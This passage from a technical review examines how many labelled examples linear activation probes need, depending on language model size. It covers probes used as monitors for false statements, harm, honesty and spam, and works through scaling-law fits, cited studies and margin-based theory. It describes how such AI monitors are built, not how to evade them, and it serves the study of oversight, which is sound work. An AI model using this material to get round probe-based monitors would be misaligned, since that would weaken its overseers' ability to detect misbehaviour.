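The calculated counts are off by a factor of 1.2 to 3.3 when the models share one constant. Using each model's own half-way point instead brings them within 20% of the measured counts for every model from 3B upwards. So the Hill function describes the individual curves well at this target, and the weak part is the rule that links the half-way point to size. But a team can find a model's own half-way point only by training probes on that model with a range of label counts, which removes much of the benefit of a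 formula.

### Small errors in the curve, large errors in the label count

The average misfit of 0.030 is large enough that it can double or halve an estimated label count. For the 7B model with 16,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.124, while the measured error is 0.15. This difference of 0.026 is slightly below average, yet the formula predicts that half as many labels would be enough to reach 0.15.

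This happens because the learning curve flattens as labels are added. For the 7B model, doubling the labels lowers the calculated error by about 0.07 at the half-way point, by 0.018 at ten times that many labels, and by only 0.002 at a hundred times. Where the curve is steeper, the same miss in error changes the calculated label count less. For the 72B model with 790 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.21 instead of 0.15. This miss is more than twice as large as the 7B model's, but the calculated label count is wrong by the same factor of about two.

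The 1.5B model has the opposite problem. Its target is only 0.016 above its calculated floor. At 200,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.139 instead of the measured 0.15, and this difference of 0.011 makes the label count 3.3 times too low.

The formula does much worse on general harm. For the 0.5B model and a target of 0.10, it gives about 2,300 labels, while the measured count is 560,000. With the fitted steepness of 0.42, it gives about 43,000, which is still 13 times too low, even though the average misfit in error for this task is then only 0.012.

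Other classifiers have the same problem. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) fitted four formulas to the accuracy of image classifiers trained on up to 600,000 images, then used them to estimate how many images would give 67% accuracy. The true number was 900,000. The formulas' estimates of accuracy at that size were off by 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images were off by 120,000 to 310,000. The paper recommends collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the formula after each. A team labelling examples for a probe could do the same, using the first fit only to decide the size of its first batch.

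### Other ways to combine size and labels

Earlier scaling laws for pretraining combine model size and data differently. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, add separate terms for the two:

$$L(N,D) = E_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In their work, $L$ is a language model's prediction loss and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E_\infty$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, and the other terms are the extra loss from limited size and limited training. Wu and Wei fit the same form to probe error and labels. Since the label term does not contain $N$, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels lowers the error by the same amount for every model. Under this form, a larger model can need fewer labels to reach a given error only because its floor is lower.

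The joint form of Kaplan and colleagues puts both terms inside one power:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

$N_c$, $D_c$ and the two exponents are fitted constants. Under this formula, a larger model needs less data to reach a given loss, but more data to come within a given percentage of its own lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that, in pretraining, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from having too little. The second probe law has the opposite relation, because its half-way point falls as the model gets larger. One difference is that pretraining data has to train all of the model's parameters, whereas a probe's labels train only the probe.

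The forms also differ when there is almost no data. The additive form gives an error that grows without limit as $D$ approaches zero, although random guessing has an average error of only 0.5. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed this form before Hoffmann's group, in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). They noticed the problem and corrected it by putting the formula inside a second function that starts at the error of random guessing. The probe law doesn't need this correction because it is defined to start at 0.5. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a similar bounded expression, $h/(1+h)$, for pretraining. Its $h$ contains $N^\gamma/D^\delta$, so a larger model needs more data to keep that term small, whereas in the probe law $h = B/(D\sqrt N)$ and a larger model needs less.

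The measurements give some support for including size in the formula for the approach to the floor. Over all five families on Truth, Wu and Wei's formula with the $\sqrt N$ term has an average misfit of 0.023, compared with 0.033 when the half-way point does not depend on size. Each family has its own $B$ in both fits, so differences between families cannot explain the improvement. The improvement is modest, and much of it probably comes from the wide range of sizes in Qwen2.5.

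Wu and Wei also tested whether the forms could predict if adding labels or moving to the next larger model would reach a target with less computation. They measured computation as parameters times labels, which leaves out the price of labelling. In 45 cases where one option needed at least twice as much computation as the other, their laws correctly predicted which needed less 33 times, the joint form 20 times and the additive form 17 times. Random guessing would be right about 22 times. The cases share tasks and models, so they are far from 45 independent tests, but the gap is large.

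Choosing between two options is easier than estimating a label count, because an error that affects both options equally does not change which is cheaper. In Wu and Wei's example, the target error on Truth is 0.13. Their laws give 14,900 labels for the 7B model and 7,230 for the 14B model, and the 14B model was indeed cheaper. But the two calculated costs differ by only 6%, much less than the usual error in the calculated label counts, so the correct choice was partly luck.

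## Evidence from studies with few labels

Wu and Wei's measurements start at 32 labels, counting both classes, so they don't cover a team that has found only five examples of a rare harmful behaviour. Smaller studies cover these lower label counts and also test whether the trend with model size holds on other data. Few of them vary model size and label count together. Wu and Wei compare their work with five earlier studies of safety probes. Three of those used several sizes of a model and one used several label counts, but none did both.

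### One to ten positive examples

The closest match is the smaller of the two papers posted in October 2026, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, which was first presented at a workshop in 2025. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a probe can learn from very few positive examples when negative ones are plentiful. To study the effect of model size, they trained probes on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to recognise spam in a public collection of emails. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. Besides linear probes, they used several other kinds, such as attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

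Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes on larger models often had a higher AUROC with the same number of positive examples. The advantage was clearest with 1 to 10 positive examples, but not every increase in model size improved the AUROC. When they tested the probes on text messages instead of emails, the 1.7B model sometimes did better than the 4B model. They plot these results but do not estimate how many fewer positive examples a larger model needs.

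They state the trend only for models from 0.6B to 14B parameters, although they also trained probes on the 32B model. They probably left it out because one kind of probe needs a second network that re-expresses each activation as a small set of active features, and they could not find such a network for the 32B model.

The shape of this trend suggests that larger models approach their floors faster, and not only that their floors are lower. Suppose two models have the same half-way point and differ only in their floors. At any label count both have the same share $r$ of the distance left to cover, so the gap between their errors is

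$$E_{\text{small}} - E_{\text{large}} = (F_{\text{small}} - F_{\text{large}})(1 - r)$$

This gap starts near zero and grows as labels are added. If the floors are equal and only the half-way points differ, the gap opens early and then closes. An advantage that is largest at 1 to 10 positive examples fits the second case. This evidence is indirect because nobody has fitted half-way points to these curves, but it agrees with Wu and Wei's finding that the half-way point falls as model size increases.

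Tyagi and Heimersheim also removed one possible cause of the trend, that a small model's probe fails merely because the model cannot recognise the spam. They asked the model in a prompt whether each email was spam and kept only the emails it classified correctly. If they filtered separately for each model, as their description suggests, the smaller models were left with easier emails, and the advantage of size could be larger than measured.

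The choice of layer is a more serious problem. They read a single layer per model, and its relative depth varied: layer 15 of 28 for the two smallest models, 18 of 36 for 4B and 8B, and 24 of 40 for 14B. In Wu and Wei's tests on Qwen2.5, the best layer for detecting false statements was 64% to 80% of the way through the model. If the same holds for spam, the 14B model had an advantage because its layer was closest to that range, and the 4B and 8B models had a disadvantage because theirs were furthest from it. The choice of layer could then explain part of the trend, including the weak result for 4B.

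Five seeds are also few, because the accuracy of a probe trained on one positive example depends heavily on which email is used, and averaging over five draws leaves much of this variation. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe spam as a relatively simple concept for modern language models, so success on it does not guarantee that a probe can detect new and complex forms of misbehaviour from a handful of examples.

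### Adding many negative examples

The "handful" in the paper's title refers only to positive examples. In the main spam experiment, on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the probes also trained on 1,750 negative examples. A probe with 10 positive examples therefore used 1,760 labels by Wu and Wei's way of counting, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable.

Negative examples, however, may take almost no work to label. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, 1,750 random prompts contain 0.175 harmful ones on average. A team could label them all negative without reading them and would usually be right.

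The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared the training set with extra negatives to a balanced one with the same number of positives, and averaged the results for the five probes with the highest AUROC. They repeated the comparison for honesty, using Llama 3.3 70B and 340 negative examples. Recall in the table below is the share of positive examples the probe correctly flags when it wrongly flags 1% of negative ones.

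| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

A simple probe shows why extra negatives help and why the help is limited. Suppose the probe takes the difference between the average positive activation and the average negative one as its weights. If individual activations vary around their class average with variance $\sigma^2$ in some irrelevant direction, the variance of the estimated difference in that direction is

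$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Five of each give $0.4\,\sigma^2$. Raising the negatives to 1,750 gives about $0.2\,\sigma^2$, the same as ten of each. Even an unlimited supply of negatives is therefore worth no more than doubling a balanced training set. The same halving occurs with 100 positives, but by then little noise remains to remove, which fits the small gains in AUROC at 50 to 150. Logistic regression is more complicated than this probe and may also learn from the negatives which features vary widely among ordinary emails.

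The benefit of extra negative emails did not clearly carry over to text messages. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra emails raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell. One possible reason is that learning in detail what ordinary office emails look like teaches a probe little about ordinary text messages.

The honesty experiment used only one model, so it provides no evidence about the effect of model size. Tyagi and Heimersheim also did not test whether extra negative examples help small models more than large ones. If extra negatives do help small models more, a team with many of them would benefit less from moving to a larger model.

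### Studies that found little or no advantage

Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, tested linear probes on 17 text classification tasks with two to four classes each, such as detecting irony in tweets or the sentiment of financial news. They prompted a language model to classify each text, took the final layer's activation, and trained a penalised logistic regression on it. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, average accuracy rose from 0.69 with 10 labels to 0.75 with 30, 0.80 with 100 and 0.83 with 400.

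These probes often needed few labels to match a much stronger model. In 13 of the 17 tasks, a probe on the 7B model did better than GPT-4 when given enough labels, while GPT-4 answered from the prompt alone. The probe needed between one label per class, for classifying a tweet's stance on atheism, and 250 per class, for one of the legal tasks. Part of this range reflects GPT-4's accuracy, which was 0.47 on the atheism task and 0.95 on the legal task.

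Larger models had no advantage. With 100 labels, average accuracy was 0.80 for the 7B model, 0.79 for the 13B version of Llama 2 and 0.79 for Stable LM Zephyr, a newer model with 3 billion parameters. The 13B model did better than the 7B model on five tasks, worse on eight and equally well on four. Its learning curve was no steeper either. Buckmann and Hill report that the gap between the two models shrank as labels were added. The 13B model gave better answers when they prompted it directly (0.66 against 0.62), so a model can give better answers without its activations being easier to classify.

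This null result is only weak evidence against the size trend, because the two Llama models are too similar in size. Under Wu and Wei's rule that labels count in proportion to the square root of model size, 100 labels on the 13B model are equivalent to $100\sqrt{13/7}$, or about 136, on the 7B model. Average accuracy on the 7B model rises by 0.02 between 100 and 250 labels, so an extra 36 labels would add less than 0.01, which would barely show in results rounded to two decimal places. A lower floor could add some accuracy, but the differences on single tasks range from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.04 and would easily hide a small effect.

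Another weakness of the comparison with the 3B model is that this model is newer and comes from a different developer, so better training may have made up for its smaller size. The paper's comparison between the models furthest apart in size also involves other differences. Probes on bge, a 326-million-parameter model, had an average accuracy of 0.73 with 100 labels, while probes on the 7B model had 0.75 with only 30. But bge's developers built it to summarise sentences as vectors, not to generate text.

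Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of model sizes in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They trained linear probes to detect whether a model needs an external tool, such as a calculator, to complete a task. Each probe read all layers at the last token and was trained on 900 labels.

| Model | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.894 | 0.831 |
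| Qwen3 4B | 0.948 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.957 | 0.907 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.952 | 0.903 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.927 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.936 | 0.849 |

In the Qwen3 family, almost all of the improvement comes between 1.7B and 4B parameters. The larger of the two Llama models is nearly nine times the size of the smaller one, but its probe error is only slightly lower (0.064 compared with 0.073), and it does worse on tasks of medium difficulty.

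This may be partly because each model had different labels. Sun and colleagues counted a task as needing a tool if the model being probed failed it without one. A larger model fails fewer tasks, so its probe has to separate different groups of tasks, which may be harder to tell apart. The easy and hard tasks also differ visibly in their text, such as in the length of the numbers to multiply. Even a small model can represent that difference, which leaves less room for a larger one to improve.

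*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used probes to grade the quality of answers to mathematics and science problems. Here too, size did not consistently help, and some smaller models did better than larger ones in both the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For example, a probe on a 1B Llama model judged whether an answer was fluent better than a probe on an 8B model did. This comparison is of accuracy, not of how many labels the probes needed.

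Checkervarty's learning curves give mixed evidence on whether probes need fewer labels on larger models. Of the 18 curves from his three smaller models (1, 8 and 12 billion parameters), 10 were still improving at 590 training examples, compared with 2 of the 12 from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The difference is consistent with larger models needing fewer labels, but all four models come from different families, so something other than size could explain it.

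Among the three smaller models, the property being probed again mattered more than model size. Checkervarty found that when the training conversations came from detailed instructions, probes for high-stakes conversations had made 78% to 88% of their total gain by 110 examples on all three models. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instructions had made only 40% of their total gain by then on the 8B model and 33% on the 12B model, and the 1B model's probe barely learned this property.

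### An earlier study with a moving target

In an earlier paper, *In-Context Probing* (2023), Amini and Ciaramita trained probes on five sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of language models that Google had trained to follow instructions. The largest model has 11 billion parameters, about 138 times as many as the smallest, which has 80 million. This ratio is close to the one in Wu and Wei's main series. With 200 labelled examples, the probes' F1 score (which combines precision and recall, averaged over classes) rose with model size on all three tasks.

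| Parameters | Medical questions with the same meaning | Hate speech in tweets | Evidence for climate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 74.4 | 65.7 | 40.9 |
| 250 million | 82.1 | 67.9 | 47.7 |
| 780 million | 83.8 | 72.4 | 53.8 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 72.7 | 57.5 |
| 11 billion | 90.0 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Nearly all of the gain on hate speech comes below one billion parameters, while the score on the other two tasks keeps rising up to the largest model.

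Amini and Ciaramita also report "sample efficiency", which they measure as the number of labelled examples a probe needs to match the same model prompted with a few worked examples. On hate speech, about 40 were enough at every model size. But the small models' prompted answers were often close to random, so their probes had a much lower target to reach. Bigger models could still have a large advantage at any common target, so these equal counts cannot settle whether model size affects the number of labels a probe needs.

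### Precedents in fine-tuning and image recognition

Researchers had asked the same question about fine-tuning, in which training changes the language model itself. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, an early language model, on varying numbers of examples. They interpolated to find how many examples each model needed to reach a given accuracy, the same measure as labels to target. The smallest BERT had two layers and vectors of 128 numbers, and the largest had 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

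Larger models needed fewer labelled examples on all three kinds of task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, and finding answers in a passage. This is the clearest earlier result on how model size affects the number of labels needed. It does not apply directly to probes, because fine-tuning can change a model's activations to suit the task, while a probe uses them as they are.

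The saving applied to new examples of the same kind as the training data. After fine-tuning on short sentences from film reviews, larger models were more accurate on other short sentences but no better on full-length reviews. A label count measured on one kind of text may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on another, as with the spam probes and text messages.

Liu and colleagues also compared models of one size pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. More pretraining text reduced the number of labelled examples a probe needed too. When a developer trains its larger models on more text, a comparison by size alone mixes the effects of size and pretraining text.

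According to Wu and Wei, Hernandez and colleagues had earlier measured a related effect of model size in fine-tuning. They measured how much extra Python code a model trained from scratch would need to match a model of the same size pretrained on English. This amount grew with the 0.38th power of model size, so doubling the size multiplied it by 1.3. In Wu and Wei's probe law, doubling the size makes each label as useful as 1.4 labels were at the original size. The two figures are not equivalent, because Hernandez and colleagues compared pretrained models with models of the same size trained from scratch, while Wu and Wei compared small and large pretrained models.

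The nearest older precedent for linear probes comes from image recognition. In *Cliff-Learning*, Wang, Zablotchi and colleagues (2023) trained probes and other classifiers on three versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. They plotted error against the number of labelled images on logarithmic axes. With few labels, the error often fell faster than any power law, a stretch they called a cliff. Better versions of CLIP had steeper cliffs. With many labels, the curves for any one training method had similar slopes across versions, and the error of linear probes levelled off.

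Some of the cliff is unavoidable, because error cannot start above chance. A curve that starts flat at chance and later falls must steepen at some point, as Wu and Wei's formula also does. The more informative result is that better models gained their advantage early and kept it without improving faster later. The probe law has the same feature. Well past the half-way point $D_0$, the share of the distance left is about $D_0/D$ for every model, so a lower half-way point reduces the number of labels needed by the same factor at any later stage.

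The precedent concerns the quality of a model more than its size. Two of the three CLIP versions have the same number of layers and vector length, and differ in how finely they divide an image. Not every model or task produced a cliff. On photographs of house numbers, the error of a CLIP probe fell much more like a power law. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cliff appears when what a model has already learned suits the new task. If so, the number of labels saved depends on the task as well as the model.

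### Agreement between the studies

The studies agree more about accuracy than about label counts.

| Study | Measure | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | AUROC with 1 to 10 positive examples | Usually better |
| Amini and Ciaramita | F1 with 200 labels | Better on all three tasks |
| Sun and colleagues | AUROC with 900 labels | Better up to 4B, then nearly flat |
| Buckmann and Hill | Accuracy with 100 labels | No advantage between 3B and 13B |
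| *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* | F1 of probes | No consistent advantage |
| Checkervarty | Share of curves still improving at 590 examples | Lower for the 27B model, from another family |
| Liu and colleagues | Labels to a given accuracy, with fine-tuning | Fewer on all tasks |

The first three studies support Wu and Wei on accuracy with a fixed number of labels, although much of the gain comes from moving away from very small models. The null results mostly come from simple tasks or narrow ranges of model size, where a modest effect would be hard to see. Only Liu and colleagues directly agree with Wu and Wei on the number of labels needed to reach a target, and they fine-tuned their models. Wu and Wei's measurements remain the only direct evidence that the half-way point falls with size within one family of language models, though the spam probes offer indirect support.

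## Why a wider activation vector need not cost more labels

Wu and Wei found that larger models need fewer labels, even though their longer activation vectors give a probe more weights to fit, which might be expected to take more data. If labels had to grow in proportion to weights, a last-token probe on the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 8,192 weights, would need about nine times as many labels as one on the smallest, with 896. The theory of linear classifiers shows how a probe with more weights can need fewer labels.

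### Counting weights

The objection has a real theorem behind it. Suppose a probe stores each of its $d$ weights in 16 bits, so that there are $2^{16d}$ possible probes. Call a probe bad if it misclassifies more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all texts. The probability that one bad probe nevertheless classifies $n$ random training examples correctly is below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is below $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The probability that any bad probe does so is therefore at most $2^{16d}e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the guarantee for a probe that makes no training mistakes:

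$$\varepsilon = \frac{16\,d\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

To guarantee at most 10% errors with 95% confidence, a probe with 896 weights needs about 99,000 labels and one with 8,192 weights about 909,000. Sharper versions of the argument do not depend on the number of bits per weight, but their error bound still grows roughly as $d/n$.

For some datasets, the number of labels needed does grow with $d$. If every text switches on exactly one of the $d$ numbers in the activation, and the label depends on which one without any pattern, a probe learns nothing about a number until it has seen an example that uses it. The bound holds for every possible dataset, including these, so it far overestimates the number of labels needed when the two classes lie well apart.

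### Measuring the margin instead

The margin of a training example is the distance from its activation to the probe's decision boundary, counted as positive if the example is on the correct side. A bound from 1999 by Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, which Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, take as their starting point, uses margins in place of the number of weights. If all $n$ training examples have a margin of at least $\gamma$ and no activation is longer than $R$, then with probability $1-\delta$

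$$\text{error} \le c\left(\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln^2 n}{n} + \frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The length $d$ has disappeared, and $R^2/\gamma^2$ has taken its place. If the margin is a tenth of the vector length, this ratio is 100, whether the vector has 896 numbers or 8,192. Larsen and Schalburg reduce the logarithmic factor and allow for some training examples with a smaller margin. Their version matches a known lower bound up to a constant, so for some datasets nobody can do better.

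The proof removes the dependence on $d$ by replacing each activation with its coordinates along $k$ random directions. This changes distances to the boundary a little, but if the margin is large, few examples change sides. The required $k$ is roughly $R^2/\gamma^2$ times a logarithm. The counting argument then applies to $k$ numbers instead of $d$, so a problem with a wide margin is in effect low-dimensional even when $d$ is large.

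The penalty on large weights limits a probe in a similar way. Any part of the weight vector at right angles to all the training activations increases the penalty without changing the training scores, so the best weight vector has no such part and is a weighted sum of the training activations. A last-token probe with 32 labels can therefore combine at most 32 independent directions on any model, though they may not be good ones.

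Under the margin bound, a wider activation vector can still need more labels, because $R$ usually grows with $d$. Wu and Wei rescale each number in the last-token activation to have the same spread across the training examples, which makes the typical vector length about $\sqrt d$. This length is 30 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 91 on the largest, so the classes must lie about three times as far apart in the largest model as in the smallest to keep the same ratio of margin to length.

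### A worked example with two Gaussian classes

In this example, each class mean lies a distance $s$ from the midpoint between the two means. Activations vary around their class mean with variance 1 in each of $d$ directions, so $s$ is in units of the noise's standard deviation. The probe trains on $n$ labelled examples, half from each class, and its weights are half the difference between the two classes' training averages.

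Put the midpoint at zero and call the class means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each of length $s$. The probe's weights are then

$$w = \mu + e$$

where $e$ is the error from averaging only $n$ examples. It has variance $1/n$ in each direction, so its squared length is about $d/n$. A new positive example is $x = \mu + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ its own noise, and its score is

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot\epsilon$$

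The first part is close to $s^2$, because $e$ points in a random direction and is nearly at right angles to $\mu$. The second part is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the length of $w$, about $\sqrt{s^2 + d/n}$. The probe is right when the total is positive, so

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + d/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. AUROC follows the same formula with the fraction multiplied by $\sqrt 2$, so 90% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965. Solving for the number of labels at which the fraction reaches a value $t$ gives

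$$n = \frac{d\,t^2}{s^2\,(s^2 - t^2)}$$

with $t = 1.28$ for 90% accuracy. The values of $s$ in the next table are invented. The half-way points refer to probe error, as elsewhere.

| Width $d$ | Separation $s$ | Labels for 90% accuracy | Half-way point | Accuracy with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 1.5 | 1,080 | 41 | 93.3% |
| 8,192 | 3 | 200 | 24 | 99.9% |
| 8,192 | 1.5 | 9,800 | 375 | 93.3% |

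The objection is right if the separation stays at 1.5, where the wider model needs nine times as many labels as the narrow one. But if the wider model's separation doubles, it needs fewer labels than the narrow one. At $s = 2.1$, it needs the same number as the narrow one, 1,080.

Separation affects the number of labels needed more than width does because it enters the formula at a higher power. When labels are few, $d/n$ is much larger than $s^2$, and the accuracy is about $\Phi(s^2\sqrt{n/d})$. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy is then proportional to $d/s^4$, so doubling the separation offsets a sixteenfold increase in width. For the ninefold increase in width within Qwen2.5, a 1.7-fold increase in separation would leave the early part of the learning curve unchanged.

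This is less than the threefold increase needed to keep the ratio of margin to length constant. In the table, the ratio is lower for the wide model with $s = 3$ (0.033) than for the narrow one (0.050), although the wide model needs fewer labels. The margin bound covers the worst dataset with a given margin, and the noise in the Gaussian example does far less harm than in that worst case.

### The geometry of learning from a few examples

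Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) develops a theory for the general case, in which each class is a cloud of points with its own size and shape. The theory is meant to explain how brains and image-recognition networks learn a new object from a handful of pictures. Its classifier, again a difference-of-means probe, averages the $m$ training examples of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the nearer average.

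The error on new examples of class $a$, when the alternative is class $b$, is $1 - \Phi(\text{SNR})$. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the dominant terms of the signal-to-noise ratio as

$$\text{SNR} = \frac12\cdot\frac{\|\Delta\|^2 + \left(R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1\right)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}\,m} + \dfrac{\|\Delta\cdot U_b\|^2}{m} + \|\Delta\cdot U_a\|^2}}$$

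Here $R_a^2$ is the variance of class $a$ around its mean, summed over all directions, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two class means divided by $R_a$.

- Signal, $\|\Delta\|^2$, is the squared distance between the class means relative to the size of cloud $a$.
- Bias, $(R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m$, arises when the clouds differ in size. The average of a few widely scattered examples tends to lie further from everything, so the classifier favours the more compact class. This shifts the probe's threshold, and therefore changes accuracy but not AUROC.
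- Dimension, $d_{\text{eff}}$, is the effective number of directions in which class $a$ varies. If the variance in direction $i$ is $R_i^2$, it equals $(\sum_i R_i^2)^2 / \sum_i R_i^4$. Equal variance in 100 directions gives 100, and variance almost entirely in one direction gives about 1.
- Overlap, $\|\Delta\cdot U_a\|^2$ and $\|\Delta\cdot U_b\|^2$, measures how much each class varies along the line between the two means. The term for class $a$ is not divided by $m$, so extra labels never remove it. It determines the lowest error this probe can reach.

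Surprisingly, a larger $d_{\text{eff}}$ reduces the error. With few labels, the main source of error is the dot product of two random vectors: the noise in the new example and the error in the training average. This dot product is a sum over directions, and its terms are as often negative as positive. When the noise is spread over 100 directions, most of the sum cancels, whereas the same total noise in one direction gives a single term with nothing to cancel it.

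Suppose each class has five examples, the clouds are equally large, the squared relative distance is 0.5, and the noise is spread evenly over the effective directions. The formula then gives an error of 19% with 10 effective directions and 0.3% with 100.

Extra directions did harm in the Gaussian example but help in the few-shot example because the two examples hold different things fixed. In the Gaussian example, each new direction adds its own unit of noise, so the cloud grows while the distance between the means stays the same. Going from 896 to 8,192 directions then cuts the squared relative distance by a factor of nine, but the noise term by only a factor of three. (The short formula gives half the Gaussian example's $d/n$ because it omits a term that matters when both classes vary in the same directions.) In the few-shot example, the relative distance stays fixed, and extra directions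 only dilute the noise. A wider vector therefore raises the number of labels needed if its extra numbers carry only new noise, and lowers it if they spread out the existing noise.

Li and colleagues report that the theory predicts measured errors well for one, two and five examples per class, both in an image-recognition network and in recordings from monkey visual cortex. They also note that the effective dimension is often much smaller than the number of neurons, so the length of an activation vector is not a reliable estimate of it.

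The term that improves can vary. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) compared parts of the human visual cortex and layers of image networks. Differences in accuracy came from the effective dimension in most network layers, but from the distance between the class means in the cortex. None of this work compares language models of different sizes. It identifies quantities that someone could measure in Qwen2.5, but doesn't predict how they change with size.

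### Weight counts and half-way points in Qwen2.5

The table below shows each model's fitted half-way point on the Truth dataset divided by the number of weights in the probe. If each weight required a fixed number of labels, the last two columns would be constant.

| Model | Weights, last-token | Weights, all-layer | Labels per weight, last-token | Labels per weight, all-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
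| 0.5B | 896 | 21,504 | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 43,008 | 0.26 | 0.047 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 73,728 | 0.062 | 0.013 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 100,352 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 245,760 | 0.013 | 0.0034 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 327,680 | 0.012 | 0.0041 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 655,360 | 0.0018 | 0.00037 |

Both columns fall by a factor of about 1,000, so the number of labels needed does not grow in proportion to the number of weights, at least across these models.

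Width predicts the falling label count almost as well as model size does. When Wu and Wei replaced the number of parameters with width in their formula for the approach to the floor, the average misfit over the five families rose only from 0.023 to 0.024. The fitted exponent was 0.93, so a model with vectors twice as long has a half-way point about half as high. The 14B and 32B models have equally long vectors, and their last-token half-way points are almost equal (65 and 63 labels), although the 32B model has more than twice as many parameters. But this is only one pair, and the all-layer probe does not show the same pattern. Since developers make models wider as they make them larger, these data cannot separate the effect of width from that of model size.

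Within one model, the probe with more weights needs more labels. On the 0.5B model, the all-layer probe has 24 times as many weights as the last-token probe, and its half-way point is about 5 times as high. On the 72B model, it has 80 times as many weights, and its half-way point is about 16 times as high. The number of weights may not be the cause, because the two probes also differ in how they train and how they combine tokens. But the comparison is compatible with a weaker form of the objection, that extra inputs require more labels when the model stays the same.

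Wu and Wei also changed the number of weights without changing the activations, by replacing the last-token probe with a small neural network that has one hidden layer. On the 7B model, a hidden layer of 256 units has over 900,000 weights, compared with 3,584 for the linear probe. With a million labels, AUROC fell by an average of 0.001 across 13 models, with a spread of about 0.01 between models. The extra weights did little harm, but any harm would be hardest to see with that many labels, so the experiment cannot show how the extra weights would affect a probe trained on 100 labels.

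In a second test, which covered small label counts, Wu and Wei passed the activation through 4, 16 or 64 intermediate numbers before computing the score, with no nonlinear step. The score is still a weighted sum of the activation values, so this version can express exactly the same probes as the ordinary one, but it has many more adjustable numbers. In 201 of 210 combinations of model size, label count and number of intermediate values, its AUROC was within two standard errors of the ordinary probe's. So a probe does not need more labels just because it has more adjustable numbers. But the test did not change the length of the activation vector, so it does not show whether a longer vector requires more labels.

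### Where the Gaussian example fails

The Gaussian example can also be checked against the measured errors. On the 0.5B model, the last-token probe's error with a million labels is about 0.26. In the formula, that corresponds to a separation of 0.45 and a half-way point of about 1,260 labels, not far from the fitted 1,788. On the 72B model, the error is about 0.06, which corresponds to a separation of 1.10. With 8,192 directions, the formula then gives a half-way point of about 1,100 labels, whereas the fitted value is 15.

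The mismatch remains even without that extrapolated value. With 32 labels, the last-token probe's AUROC on the 72B model was 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's. If the all-layer probe did no worse than chance, the last-token probe's AUROC was at least 0.78, so its error was at most 0.22, compared with the 0.46 given by the formula.

So the increase in separation implied by the lower floor is only enough to offset the effect of the extra width, and something else must explain why the half-way point fell so far. The noise may be spread unevenly across the vector's directions. A half-way point of 15 would fit a cloud with about 110 equally noisy directions and no noise in the remaining 8,000 or so. A penalised probe might also find a better direction than the plain difference of means.

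The floor may also be a poor guide to separation. If part of the remaining error on Truth comes from facts the model never learned, true and false statements about the facts it does know could be separated by much more than 1.10. These explanations are compatible, and the learning curves alone are not enough to distinguish them.

### When shortening the vector helps

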